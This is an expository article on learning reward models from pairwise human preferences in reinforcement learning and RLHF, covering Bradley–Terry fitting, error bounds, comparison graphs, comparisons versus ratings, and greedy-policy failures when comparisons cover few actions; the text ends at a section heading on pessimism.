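# Learning reward models from pairwise preferences when comparisons cover few of the possible actions

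## Learning from comparisons and learning from scalar rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from feedback on its behaviour. In the standard setting, the feedback is a scalar reward, a single number that scores what the program just did, such as points in a video game. Many tasks have no such score, so researchers often ask a human judge which of two attempts is better, which is easier than scoring each one. A program can infer a reward function from many of these comparisons and then learn to act as if the environment had supplied it. Learning from comparisons is called preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

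Learning from comparisons and learning from scalar rewards both produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions. It is hard to say whether the two policies will be about equally good, partly because that question combines several others, and partly because people compare only a small fraction of the actions a policy could take.

### States, policies and values

At each step the environment is in some state *s*, which includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent (the program that acts) takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from start to finish produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory. The number of steps in a trajectory is the horizon, *H*.

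If every step earns a reward *r(s, a)*, a trajectory's return is the sum of those rewards. Both the policy and the environment can be random, so the usual goal is a high expected return *J(π)*, the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce. Many treatments also multiply each later reward by another factor of γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that a reward counts for more the sooner it arrives.

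A value function *V(s)* gives the expected return from state *s* onwards under some policy. A Q-function *Q(s, a)* gives the same quantity with the first action fixed. Reward and value can differ. For a chess program that earns 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, a queen sacrifice that forces mate three moves later has a reward of 0 but a value close to 1. Someone who knows the best achievable Q-function can act optimally without further planning by following the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

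The same framework applies to language models. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats the prompt as the state and the complete response as the action. The horizon is then 1, so reward and value are the same.

### One temporal-difference update

The obvious way to estimate a value is to wait. Run the policy to the end, add up the rewards, and move the estimate towards the total. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates after a single step instead:

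V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here *s′* is the next state and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the TD error, the difference between the old estimate and a newer one that includes one step of real experience.

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates this with a drive home. The "reward" for each leg is the minutes it took, and the value of a place is the expected minutes still to go. Fewer minutes are better, but the sign does not matter for pure prediction. A driver leaves the highway expecting 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later she is stuck behind a truck on a narrow road and expects another 10. With no discounting, the target for the highway exit is 10 + 10 = 20 minutes, the TD error is 5, and a step size of ½ moves the estimate from 15 to 17.5.

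She arrives 23 minutes after leaving the highway. If she had waited for that outcome, the error would have been 8 and the new estimate 19. The TD target was too low because it relied on her guess of 10 minutes behind the truck, when the true figure was 13. Fitting one estimate to a later one is called bootstrapping. It always carries this risk, but it lets the learner use each step immediately. In an early paper on the method, Sutton argued that it makes better use of experience than waiting does, and traced its first well-known use to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program.

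### One Bradley–Terry probability

A comparison yields no number to average, so a learner needs some assumption that connects choices to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose clip A earns 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 over three steps, a total of 2.0, and clip B earns 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a total of 1.0. For this difference of 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a judge picks A. The probability would be 0.95 if the difference were 3, and 0.5 if the totals were equal. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings used to predict who wins.

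Adding 10 to both totals leaves the probability at 0.73. Comparisons therefore carry information about differences in reward and none about its absolute level.

The link function turns a reward difference into a probability. The S-shaped curve above is one option, but any link function has to be gradual. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), Wang, Liu and Jin prove that if judges always pick the better trajectory, however small the margin, the best policy can be impossible to identify. The learner can then infer only the order of the rewards, but it also needs the size of the differences to decide whether a risky action is worth taking.

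### The two procedures

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built the training loop that much later work follows. The current policy produces trajectories. The program cuts pairs of clips from them, each one to two seconds long, and a person marks the better clip, calls a tie, or declines to compare. Training then adjusts a neural network, the reward model, to make all the choices so far as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy against the reward model's scores. Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

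*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the version for language models, which starts from a model already tuned on good example answers. Labellers then compare two answers to the same prompt. In one case from a public dataset, a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. The reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then raises the policy's average score, while a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, build the reward model into the policy and skip the separate reinforcement learning stage.

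With scalar rewards, there is no reward model to fit. Each record in the data holds a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. Q-learning, a common form of TD learning, moves *Q(s, a)* towards a target equal to the reward plus the discounted value of the action currently estimated to be best in the next state. The greedy policy then chooses the action with the highest Q-value in each state. As Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) explain in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the optimal Q-function is the only one that equals this target, averaged over possible next states, for every state and action.

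### Why anyone asks for comparisons

Learning from human choices would be hard to justify if a trustworthy reward were available for every step, but such a reward is hard to obtain. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write that function. If the function is only approximate, the robot may maximise it and ruin the egg. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lists workarounds that engineers have used, including accelerometers to detect an opening door and thermal cameras to detect pouring. People can also judge behaviour that they could not perform themselves. For example, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of comparisons.

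This is still the standard motivation. *PrefO2O* (2026) repeats it for robot learning and adds that a relative judgement is often easier to give than a demonstration, in which each action has to be right.

### Three differences that one question runs together

Learning from comparisons usually differs from learning from scalar rewards in the form of the label, how much behaviour the label covers, and how the learner fits it. These can vary independently, so a finding that "preferences do as well as rewards" may concern only one of these differences.

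**A choice or a number.** Anyone who has two numerical scores can work out which is higher, so, as Wang and colleagues observe, a comparison arguably contains less information than a pair of rewards. That argument is sound for numbers from a game engine. It fails for numbers from people. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each, and at random asked each worker either for numbers or for choices between pairs. They then turned the numbers into choices and counted errors. (For taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, they counted disagreements between workers.)

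| Task | Error, direct choice | Error, number turned into choice | Median time, choices | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
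| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Direct choices had lower error and took less time in every task, though the difference in error was small for taglines. People evidently do not compare items by scoring each one first. But a choice carries only one bit of information, and Shah and colleagues show that choices are better overall only when their noise is low enough to make up for this. Comparisons can be useful even when people give scores. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes a system that converts people's real-time numerical ratings into comparisons before fitting a reward model.

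Both comparisons and scalar rewards can apply to a whole trajectory or to a single step. When a person prefers one trajectory to another, the learner isn't told which moment decided the choice. It has to spread the credit over the steps, typically by assuming that the trajectory's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards. A judge can instead compare two actions in the same state. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) treats these as different kinds of feedback, neither of which reduces directly to the other. Scalar rewards can likewise label each step, as when a game awards points on every move, or a whole trajectory, as with the result of a chess game. If whole-trajectory comparisons do worse than per-step rewards in an experiment, the cause may be the missing detail about steps rather than the use of comparisons.

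**Supervised learning or bootstrapping.** A reward model learns from fixed targets, since a judge's recorded choice doesn't change during training. TD learning uses targets that contain its own current estimates, so an error about a late state can spread to earlier ones. Supervised learning also works with scalar labels, and earlier systems fitted reward models to people's numerical ratings by regression. TD learning can likewise use a reward learned from comparisons. In PEBBLE, the agent fits a reward model to comparisons, rescores all its stored experience with that model, and then trains a Q-function on the learned rewards by minimizing the squared TD error. PPO for language models usually trains a value function on the reward model's scores too. So a system often doesn't have to choose between comparisons and TD learning, but one that combines them can suffer from errors in both the reward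 model and the value function.

The cleanest tests hold most of this constant. Christiano and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning algorithm on the true reward and on the learned one, which isolates how switching to comparisons affects performance.

Learning also depends on who chooses the data. An online learner collects new data as its policy improves, while an offline learner has only a fixed dataset. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that a small number of comparisons gave results competitive with reward-based learning. However, their algorithm works online and selects the trajectory pairs likely to be most informative, which an offline learner cannot do.

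### Suboptimality

To say that two policies are of similar quality, one needs a yardstick that ignores how each was trained. The theory uses suboptimality:

SubOpt(π̂) = J(π_comparator) − J(π̂)

The learned policy is π̂, and both terms use the true reward rather than the reward model's estimate. Zhu and colleagues compare π̂ with the optimal policy. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows comparison with any target policy, which is more useful when the data contain little information about the optimal one.

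A more accurate reward model can lead to a policy with higher suboptimality. Suppose three answers to a prompt have true rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. A reward model that scores them 7, 4 and −20 is far off, but its greedy policy still picks the best answer and has a suboptimality of 0. A model that scores them 0.85, 0.9 and 0.1 is off by at most 0.15, but those errors make its greedy policy pick the second answer, for a suboptimality of 0.2.

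### Why comparisons touch so few actions

One reason is the number of possible behaviours. With four actions and ten steps, there are 4¹⁰, or just over a million, possible action sequences. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each of their simulated robotics tasks, which cover at most 1,400 clips. Even recorded behaviour is too much to compare exhaustively. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that *N* recorded segments make *N(N − 1)/2* pairs, so methods use a fixed budget of queries. A thousand clips make 499,500 pairs, which would take a judge about 555 hours at four seconds per pair.

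More labelling would have limited benefit, because the clips come from whatever policy was running at the time, and that policy takes some actions often and others rarely. If it takes an action 1% of the time in some state, then 100 comparisons between independently drawn actions in that state will include it about twice on average, and there is a 13% chance that they miss it entirely. Most states get far fewer than 100 comparisons, and a prompt in a language-model dataset may have only a handful of responses. The problem is worse early in training. Lee and colleagues note that an untrained agent acts at random, reaches few distinct states, and produces clips that a person can hardly judge.

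Chi and colleagues describe the same gap in logs of scalar rewards, where the old policy may rarely have visited the states and actions that matter most to a good policy. Full coverage is seldom realistic, so theorists usually measure how well the data represent one comparator policy, using a concentrability coefficient. The reward model returns a score for every action, including those nobody has compared, and a greedy policy takes the action with the highest score.

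## How a reward model is fitted to pairwise comparisons

The usual way to fit a reward model is maximum likelihood, which picks the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The model's score for an action that appears in no comparison is a by-product of fitting the actions that do.

### The logistic loss

The logistic loss for one comparison is −log p, where p is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the judge's choice. Training minimises the sum of these losses. The loss is 0.05 if the model scores the winner 3 points above the loser, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 3.05 if it scores the winner 3 points below.

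Each comparison raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to that outcome. If the model predicted the outcome with probability 0.95, this factor is only 0.05. The adjustments cancel out when the predicted win rates match the observed ones. Suppose action A beats action B in seven comparisons out of ten. The best fit predicts a 70% win rate, which requires a reward gap of ln(7/3), or 0.85. If B also beats C in eight out of ten, the gap between B and C is ln 4, or 1.39. The fitted gap between A and C is then 2.23, so the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

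Sometimes no best fit exists. If A wins all ten comparisons, widening the reward gap always lowers the loss, so the gap grows without limit. This is common because, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, preference datasets typically contain only one comparison between any two responses. A neural network reduces the problem by sharing parameters across many responses. Theorists usually cap the rewards instead. Zhu and colleagues, for example, search only among parameter vectors of length at most *B*.

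### Rewards up to a constant

Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward, so the fit needs a convention to set it. Zhu and colleagues require the parameters to sum to zero. Zhan and colleagues instead score each policy by its expected reward minus that of a reference policy, which cancels the unknown constant.

If judges compare only responses to the same prompt, the comparisons leave an unknown additive constant in the rewards for each prompt. These constants do no harm when the horizon is 1, because the policy cannot choose its prompt. Over longer horizons, a constant can matter. For example, if all the clips in a dataset have the same length, adding 1 to the reward of every step changes no comparison, but it encourages a policy to prolong the episode.

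The scale of the fitted rewards depends on how consistently the judges choose. If two judges had the same values but one was more careful, the rewards fitted to the careful judge's choices would be further apart.

### Error in a linear reward model

Zhu and colleagues study the case where the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a). In a language model, φ might be the output of the pre-trained network with its last layer removed. The fitted weights are θ̂ and the true ones are θ*. Their Lemma 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

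‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ + λI) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

Here *n* is the number of comparisons, *C* is a fixed constant and λ is any positive number. The constant γ measures how informative the comparisons are, and its size matters a great deal.

Let x be the difference between the feature vectors of the two actions in a comparison. The matrix Σ is the average of x xᵀ over all comparisons, and I is the identity matrix. If e = θ̂ − θ* is the error in the weights, then eᵀΣe is the average of (e · x)², which is the mean squared error in the predicted reward gaps over the pairs that judges compared. Apart from the λ terms, the lemma bounds the square root of this mean squared error, and four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

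This guarantee does not cover other pairs. Suppose the features of an answer are its accuracy and its length, and both answers in every pair have the same length. The length entry of x is then always 0, so any weight on length fits the data equally well. If the lengths differ by one unit in 1% of the pairs, independently of accuracy, the bound on the length weight is ten times as large as it would be if they differed by one unit in every pair. Reducing it to the same size would take 100 times as many comparisons.

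When two features always vary together, comparisons can't separate their weights. If one answer in every pair is one unit longer and one unit more accurate than the other, the comparisons determine only the sum of the weights on length and accuracy. A model that puts all the weight on accuracy makes the same predictions on this data as one that puts it all on length, but only the second gives a high reward to a long, inaccurate answer.

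The λ terms make the bound apply in every direction, but they add no information. In directions where the comparisons do not vary at all, the bound only limits the error to about *B*, and Zhu and colleagues had already assumed a limit of that size.

### Comparisons as a graph

When actions share no features, each action has a separate reward to estimate. The data then form a graph, with a point for each action and a line between any two actions that someone has compared. The matrix Σ becomes the graph's Laplacian, a standard matrix that encodes which points are connected and the weight of each line.

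Suppose judges compare A, B and C with one another, and D with E, but never compare across the two groups. Raising or lowering the rewards of both D and E by 5 does not change the predicted probabilities for any pair the judges compared. The data are therefore consistent with D and E being the two best actions or the two worst, and more comparisons within the groups would not settle which. A reward model with shared features will still rank all five, but how it ranks the groups against each other depends on the features, not on any judge's comparison between them.

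A connected graph is enough to identify every reward gap, though its shape affects the error. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, work out how the total squared error grows with the number of actions *d* when the comparisons fall evenly on the lines of the graph:

| Graph | Worst-case squared error, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Every action against every other | d²/n |
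| Star: one reference action against all the others | d²/n |
| Path: each action against the next one only | between d³/n and d⁴/n |
| Barbell: two fully compared groups with one line between them | between d³/n and d⁴/n |

Comparing every answer with one reference answer therefore gives the same error as comparing all pairs, up to a constant factor. On a path, errors build up from one link to the next. In the barbell, every estimated gap between the two groups depends on a single link, which receives a tiny share of the comparisons. Shah and colleagues tested five graph shapes on three estimation tasks, with 140 online workers for each task. The complete graph generally gave the lowest error and the path the highest.

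Disconnected graphs also occur in practice. Shah and colleagues could not estimate scores from their experiment on guessing ages from photographs because its comparison graph was not connected. An offline learner cannot collect new comparisons to connect the graph.

### How much information one comparison carries

Suppose two actions have a true reward gap of x, so that the better one wins with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to x is 1 − p when the better action wins and −p when it loses. The variance of that slope is p(1 − p), which statisticians call the Fisher information of one comparison. After *n* independent comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about

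1 / √( n · p(1 − p) )

A standard error of 0.1 therefore needs 100/(p(1 − p)) comparisons.

| True reward gap | Better action wins | p(1 − p) | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | about 500 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | about 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 2.2 million |

The size of a large reward gap can be estimated only from how often the worse action wins. At a gap of 10, it wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and a precise estimate requires about 100 such wins.

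With scalar ratings, unlike comparisons, the precision of the estimated reward gap between two actions does not depend on the gap's size. If a rater scores the gap directly with noise of standard deviation 1, 100 ratings give a standard error of 0.1. If the rater scores each action separately with the same noise, reaching that standard error takes 200 ratings of each action, or 400 in total. 400 comparisons can achieve the same precision only when the two actions are about equally good.

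The size of the gap is hard to estimate, but its direction is not. At a gap of 5, a single comparison identifies the better action 99.3% of the time, which is enough if the learner only has to choose between those two actions. The size matters when the learner must weigh one gap against another, for example when an action improves one outcome and worsens another.

Intermediate actions can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose two actions differ in reward by 10, and nine others are spaced evenly between them, so that neighbours differ by 1. Estimating the total gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 51,000 comparisons in total between neighbours, but 2.2 million if the two actions are compared directly. The path graph is therefore much more efficient than direct comparison here, although it did badly among actions of similar quality.

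### The exponential factor in the theorems

The quantity p(1 − p) is also the curvature of the logistic loss, which is how it enters Lemma 3.1. The fitted weights minimise the loss, so the loss at θ̂ cannot be higher than at θ*. But the loss curves upwards between the two points by at least γ times the squared error measured through Σ. To offset that rise, the loss must slope downwards at θ* towards θ̂. That slope comes only from chance in the judges' choices, and it shrinks like √(d/n). The error therefore cannot be much larger than √(d/n)/γ.

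Since the curvature has to hold for every pair the data might contain, γ takes the value of p(1 − p) at a large gap. Zhu and colleagues define it as

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB))

where *L* is the largest length of a feature vector. This is exactly p(1 − p) at a gap of *LB*. Rewards can lie anywhere between −LB and LB, so gaps can reach 2LB, and their later theorem for rankings that have been split into pairs uses that larger value.

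Zhan and colleagues use a similar constant, κ, for reward models that need not be linear. It is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward gaps. The number of comparisons they require grows with κ², which is roughly exp(2r_max) under the Bradley–Terry model, where r_max is the largest reward a trajectory can have. For an r_max of 10, κ² is about 485 million. They give the equivalent factor in Zhu and colleagues' result as exp(4LB).

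That is far worse than the scaling in the worked example, which was 1/(p(1 − p)), or about 22,000 at a gap of 10, rather than its square. The proof combines the lowest possible curvature with the highest possible noise, but a comparison with low curvature also has little noise, because p(1 − p) is both the curvature and the variance of the outcome.

It is unclear how much of the exponential growth in error is unavoidable when a dataset contains many actions at varied distances. In their 2014 paper, Shah and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that includes a factor exponential in the reward range, and a lower bound that does not. However, they show in their 2015 paper that the worst-case error grows without limit if the rewards have no cap. An online learner that chooses its comparisons carefully can avoid the exponential factor.

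These formulas measure the reward range relative to the judges' noise, so the range may be small for difficult judgements. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. If every pair had the same reward gap, that rate would imply a gap of about 1.6, at which a comparison provides more than half of the maximum information. The exponential factor is more of a concern when some options are obviously terrible.

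### Whether people compare more reliably than they score

The noise level of 1 for the 100 scalar ratings in the example was an assumption. People's scores may be much noisier, in which case comparisons could still be more accurate. Shah and colleagues prove that, when measurements are spread evenly over the items, the error of both methods grows with the number of items and shrinks with the number of labels in the same way, so which method is more accurate depends only on the noise and the reward range. They suggest measuring the noise on a few items with known answers before deciding which labels to collect.

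Their own measurements favour comparisons, but less than their 2014 paper indicated, as the 2015 paper revises several of the figures. When workers estimated distances between cities, 17% of direct choices were wrong, compared with 20% of the choices derived from their estimates, down from the 2014 paper's 46%. For product taglines the result reversed, with 44% disagreement among direct choices and 42% among derived ones. Direct choices had lower error in the other six tasks.

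Shah and colleagues also estimated item scores from the answers of five randomly chosen workers per method, and repeated this 100 times. They evaluated the estimates by squared error and by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | Squared error, choices | Squared error, numbers | Kendall's tau, choices | Kendall's tau, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
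| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distance between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Choices gave a better order in every task. On spelling, the two methods had almost the same squared error and similar raw error rates. The distance result needs some caution because a tau of 0.085 means about 46% of pairs are in the wrong order, which matches the error rate that the 2015 paper replaced. The estimates are identical in both papers.

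*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalyses data from these experiments and finds clearer evidence of a difference between direct and derived choices in the more subjective tasks (photo ages, search results and taglines). Such a difference does not always favour comparisons, as the revised tagline figures show.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five specialists for each of three categories. Each specialist rated the paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and coloration, then took a two-day break and compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities. Specialists agreed more when comparing. Kendall's W, which measures agreement on the ranking (1 is perfect agreement), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.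 All five specialists gave the same verdict 42.4% of the time when comparing pairs, and 28.7% of the time when the researchers derived verdicts on the same pairs from the ratings.

One cause was that the specialists used the scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons avoid this problem. But a five-point scale also produces many ties, so a finer one might have narrowed the gap. The specialists also always rated the paintings before comparing them, so they already knew the paintings by then.

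The comparisons also took more expert time, about 108 hours against 7 for the ratings. One specialist's comparisons took about 7 hours and had a correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from the full panel's comparisons. Three specialists' ratings took about 1.4 hours in total and had a correlation of 0.910 with the ranking from the full panel's ratings. The two reference rankings differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that ratings can be the better use of a fixed amount of time. Zhao and colleagues compared half of all possible pairs, which is probably more than most uses require.

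Comparing behaviour may not be easier than rating it. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people reported less mental effort when rating behaviour than when comparing it. They add that a judge comparing two bad clips can call them equal but cannot record that both are bad. Their method uses ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" without assuming that the steps between them are equal. It draws one trajectory from each rating class and trains the reward model to put the trajectories in the order of their ratings.

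The advantage of comparisons over absolute scores may not hold for AI judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) asked language models to assess only whether responses followed instructions. Assertive, wordy or flattering responses swayed the models' pairwise choices more than their absolute scores.

### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum argue that choices leave out the information a developer most needs. Suppose one model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another improves the style of the answers on two other prompts. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, although the first is clearly preferable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the preferred model from such choices, because the same choices can occur whichever model is preferred.

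Their proof treats each choice as certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rate over repeated comparisons would give the size of each reward gap. Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and the same is true of the medical error. Both win rates p are close to 100%, so p(1 − p) is close to 0 and the data can barely distinguish a large gap from a huge one. More fundamentally, they doubt that the consistency of people's choices measures importance at all.

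Instead of choosing between two responses, five labellers stated how much they would pay to replace one with the other, giving more than 25,000 answers. They said this took 6–10% longer than choosing. In one test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also state which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices.

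The results were more modest when Whitfill and Slocum fine-tuned a full language model. On new pairs, the version trained on amounts favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time, and the version trained on choices did so 51.1% of the time. When each pair was weighted by the stated amount, these figures rose to 56.7% and 52.8%. The amounts are hypothetical because nobody paid them. The labels also still compare two responses, so the results support adding a number to each comparison but not scoring each response alone.

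A less demanding compromise is to ask annotators whether the winner is slightly or significantly better. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes using the answer either to require a larger reward gap for stronger preferences or to replace the all-or-nothing label with a value between 0 and 1.

### Rankings of several items

A judge can also rank *K* responses at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks a favorite, then a favorite from those left, and so on. Each response's chance of being picked is exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the responses not yet picked. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the judge picks the best response first with probability 0.67 and then the second best with probability 0.73, so the correct ranking has a probability of 0.49.

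One can fit this model directly or split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and use the ordinary logistic loss, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the true reward and that the direct fit has lower variance when the dataset is large. The pairs from one ranking are not independent. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs but has only 24 possible outcomes, so it carries at most 4.6 bits, while six separate comparisons could carry up to 6 bits.

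Rankings quickly become hard for people as they get longer, and both Zhu and colleagues and Shah and colleagues cite advice to use no more than seven items. Shah and colleagues analyse a simpler task, in which the judge only picks the best of several items. For a small fixed number of items, this changes the error by a constant factor but not how the error grows with the number of actions.

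## What happens to the policy where comparisons are missing

### One unlucky comparison

Suppose judges compare answers A and B a million times, but compare A with a third answer, C, only once. A is the best answer, and B and C each have a true reward 1 lower. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C wins its one comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If C wins, maximum likelihood raises its estimated reward above A's without limit, or as far as the training allows, because C appears in no other comparison. The greedy policy then always picks C and has a suboptimality of 1.

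After a million comparisons, the estimated gap between A and B has a standard error of about 0.002, but those comparisons contain no information about C. Ten million comparisons between A and B would leave the chance of failure at 27%, whereas ten more between A and C would cut it to about 5%. Failure also becomes more likely as the number of rarely compared answers grows. With ten answers like C, each compared with A once, at least one would be preferred to A 96% of the time.

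*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives this example with 1,000 comparisons between A and B. It also proves that for any dataset size *n* there is a three-action problem in which the greedy policy has a suboptimality of at least 1 with probability at least 0.09. In that problem, each comparison involves C with probability 1/*n*, so C appears exactly once about 37% of the time, and it wins that single comparison 27% of the time.

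The result requires C's share of the data to shrink as the dataset grows. If every pair keeps a fixed share, C eventually appears in many comparisons and the fitted rewards converge on the true ones. Preference data for language models are more like the shrinking case, because the same pair seldom appears twice.

### The same failure with scalar labels

This failure can also occur when raters give scores instead of comparisons. Suppose they score A and B a million times each and C once, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The learner then knows A's average almost exactly. If the noise in C's single score is greater than 1, which has a probability of 0.16, the score exceeds A's average and the greedy policy picks C. With ten answers like C, at least one would exceed A's average 82% of the time. The probability of 0.16 for a single answer is lower than 0.27 only because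 of the assumed noise level, and a standard deviation of about 1.6 would make the two equal.

The two kinds of label differ in the size of the mistake. When C's single score is above A's average, the gap averages only about 0.5, while the reward fitted to a single win rises to the cap. The size of the mistake doesn't affect a greedy policy, but it matters if training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

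*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the fitting method by comparing two methods on the same numerical ratings. One fits each rating directly, and the other fits the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt. Fitting differences helps if some prompts attract high ratings whatever the answer, because subtraction removes that effect. If the effect is small, fitting differences can have higher variance. Neither method is better for every linear reward model. Both need an assumption about coverage to ensure that a small error in the predicted differences leads to small suboptimality.

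### Four actions for which greedy choice fails

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of failure in linear reward models. Their construction has four actions with three features each, and the true feature weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. Judges compare a₁ with a₂ in *n* − 1 comparisons and a₂ with a₃ in the remaining one.

| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if a₂ beats a₃ (large *n*) |
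|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Actions a₁ and a₂ differ only in their second feature, so the many comparisons between them give an accurate estimate of that feature's weight. The first feature's weight depends only on the single comparison between a₂ and a₃. If a₂ wins, which again has probability 0.27, the fit makes this weight as large as the cap allows. The paper caps the length of the weight vector at 2 and makes the weights sum to zero, which puts the first weight at about 1.36 when it should be −1. The greedy policy then picks a₁ and loses 1.0 compared with a₄.

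Theorem 3.9 states that the greedy policy's expected suboptimality in this problem is at least 0.1 for every *n* above 1. One step of the published proof requires *n* above 500, but this hardly matters because the theorem's point is that more data of this kind does not help. For large *n*, the expected suboptimality is close to 0.27.

The best action, a₄, appears in no comparison. The data still determine its reward relative to a₃, because the two differ only in the second feature, which the comparisons between a₁ and a₂ measure well. A learner that avoided every untested action would therefore miss the best one. When actions share features, the comparisons need to measure the features that determine an action's reward, but they need not include the action itself.

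### Single-policy and all-policy concentrability

The usual concentrability coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where d^π is how often π visits a state and takes an action there, and μ is how often that state and action appear in the data. Single-policy concentrability is the coefficient of one comparator policy. All-policy concentrability is the largest coefficient of any policy the learner might choose.

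In the A/B/C example, A makes up half of the roughly two million answers in the comparisons, so the policy that always picks A has a coefficient of 2 and is covered very well. The policy that always picks C has a coefficient of about two million, so all-policy concentrability is also about two million.

For linear reward models, Zhu and colleagues measure coverage through features:

‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ_π − v)‖

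Here φ_π is the average feature vector of the actions that π takes, *v* is a reference vector, and Σ is the matrix of feature differences from the estimation bound (Lemma 3.1). The norm is large if π differs from the reference in a way that the two actions in a compared pair rarely differ. If the reference is B and λ is negligible, the norm is about 1 for A and about 1,000 for C.

A guarantee for the greedy policy generally needs all-policy coverage, since one badly overrated action is enough to make the policy choose wrongly. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), the suboptimality of methods that trust their point estimates depends on the worst error across all actions, while that of a pessimistic method depends only on its uncertainty about the best action.

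### How pessimism chooses a policy

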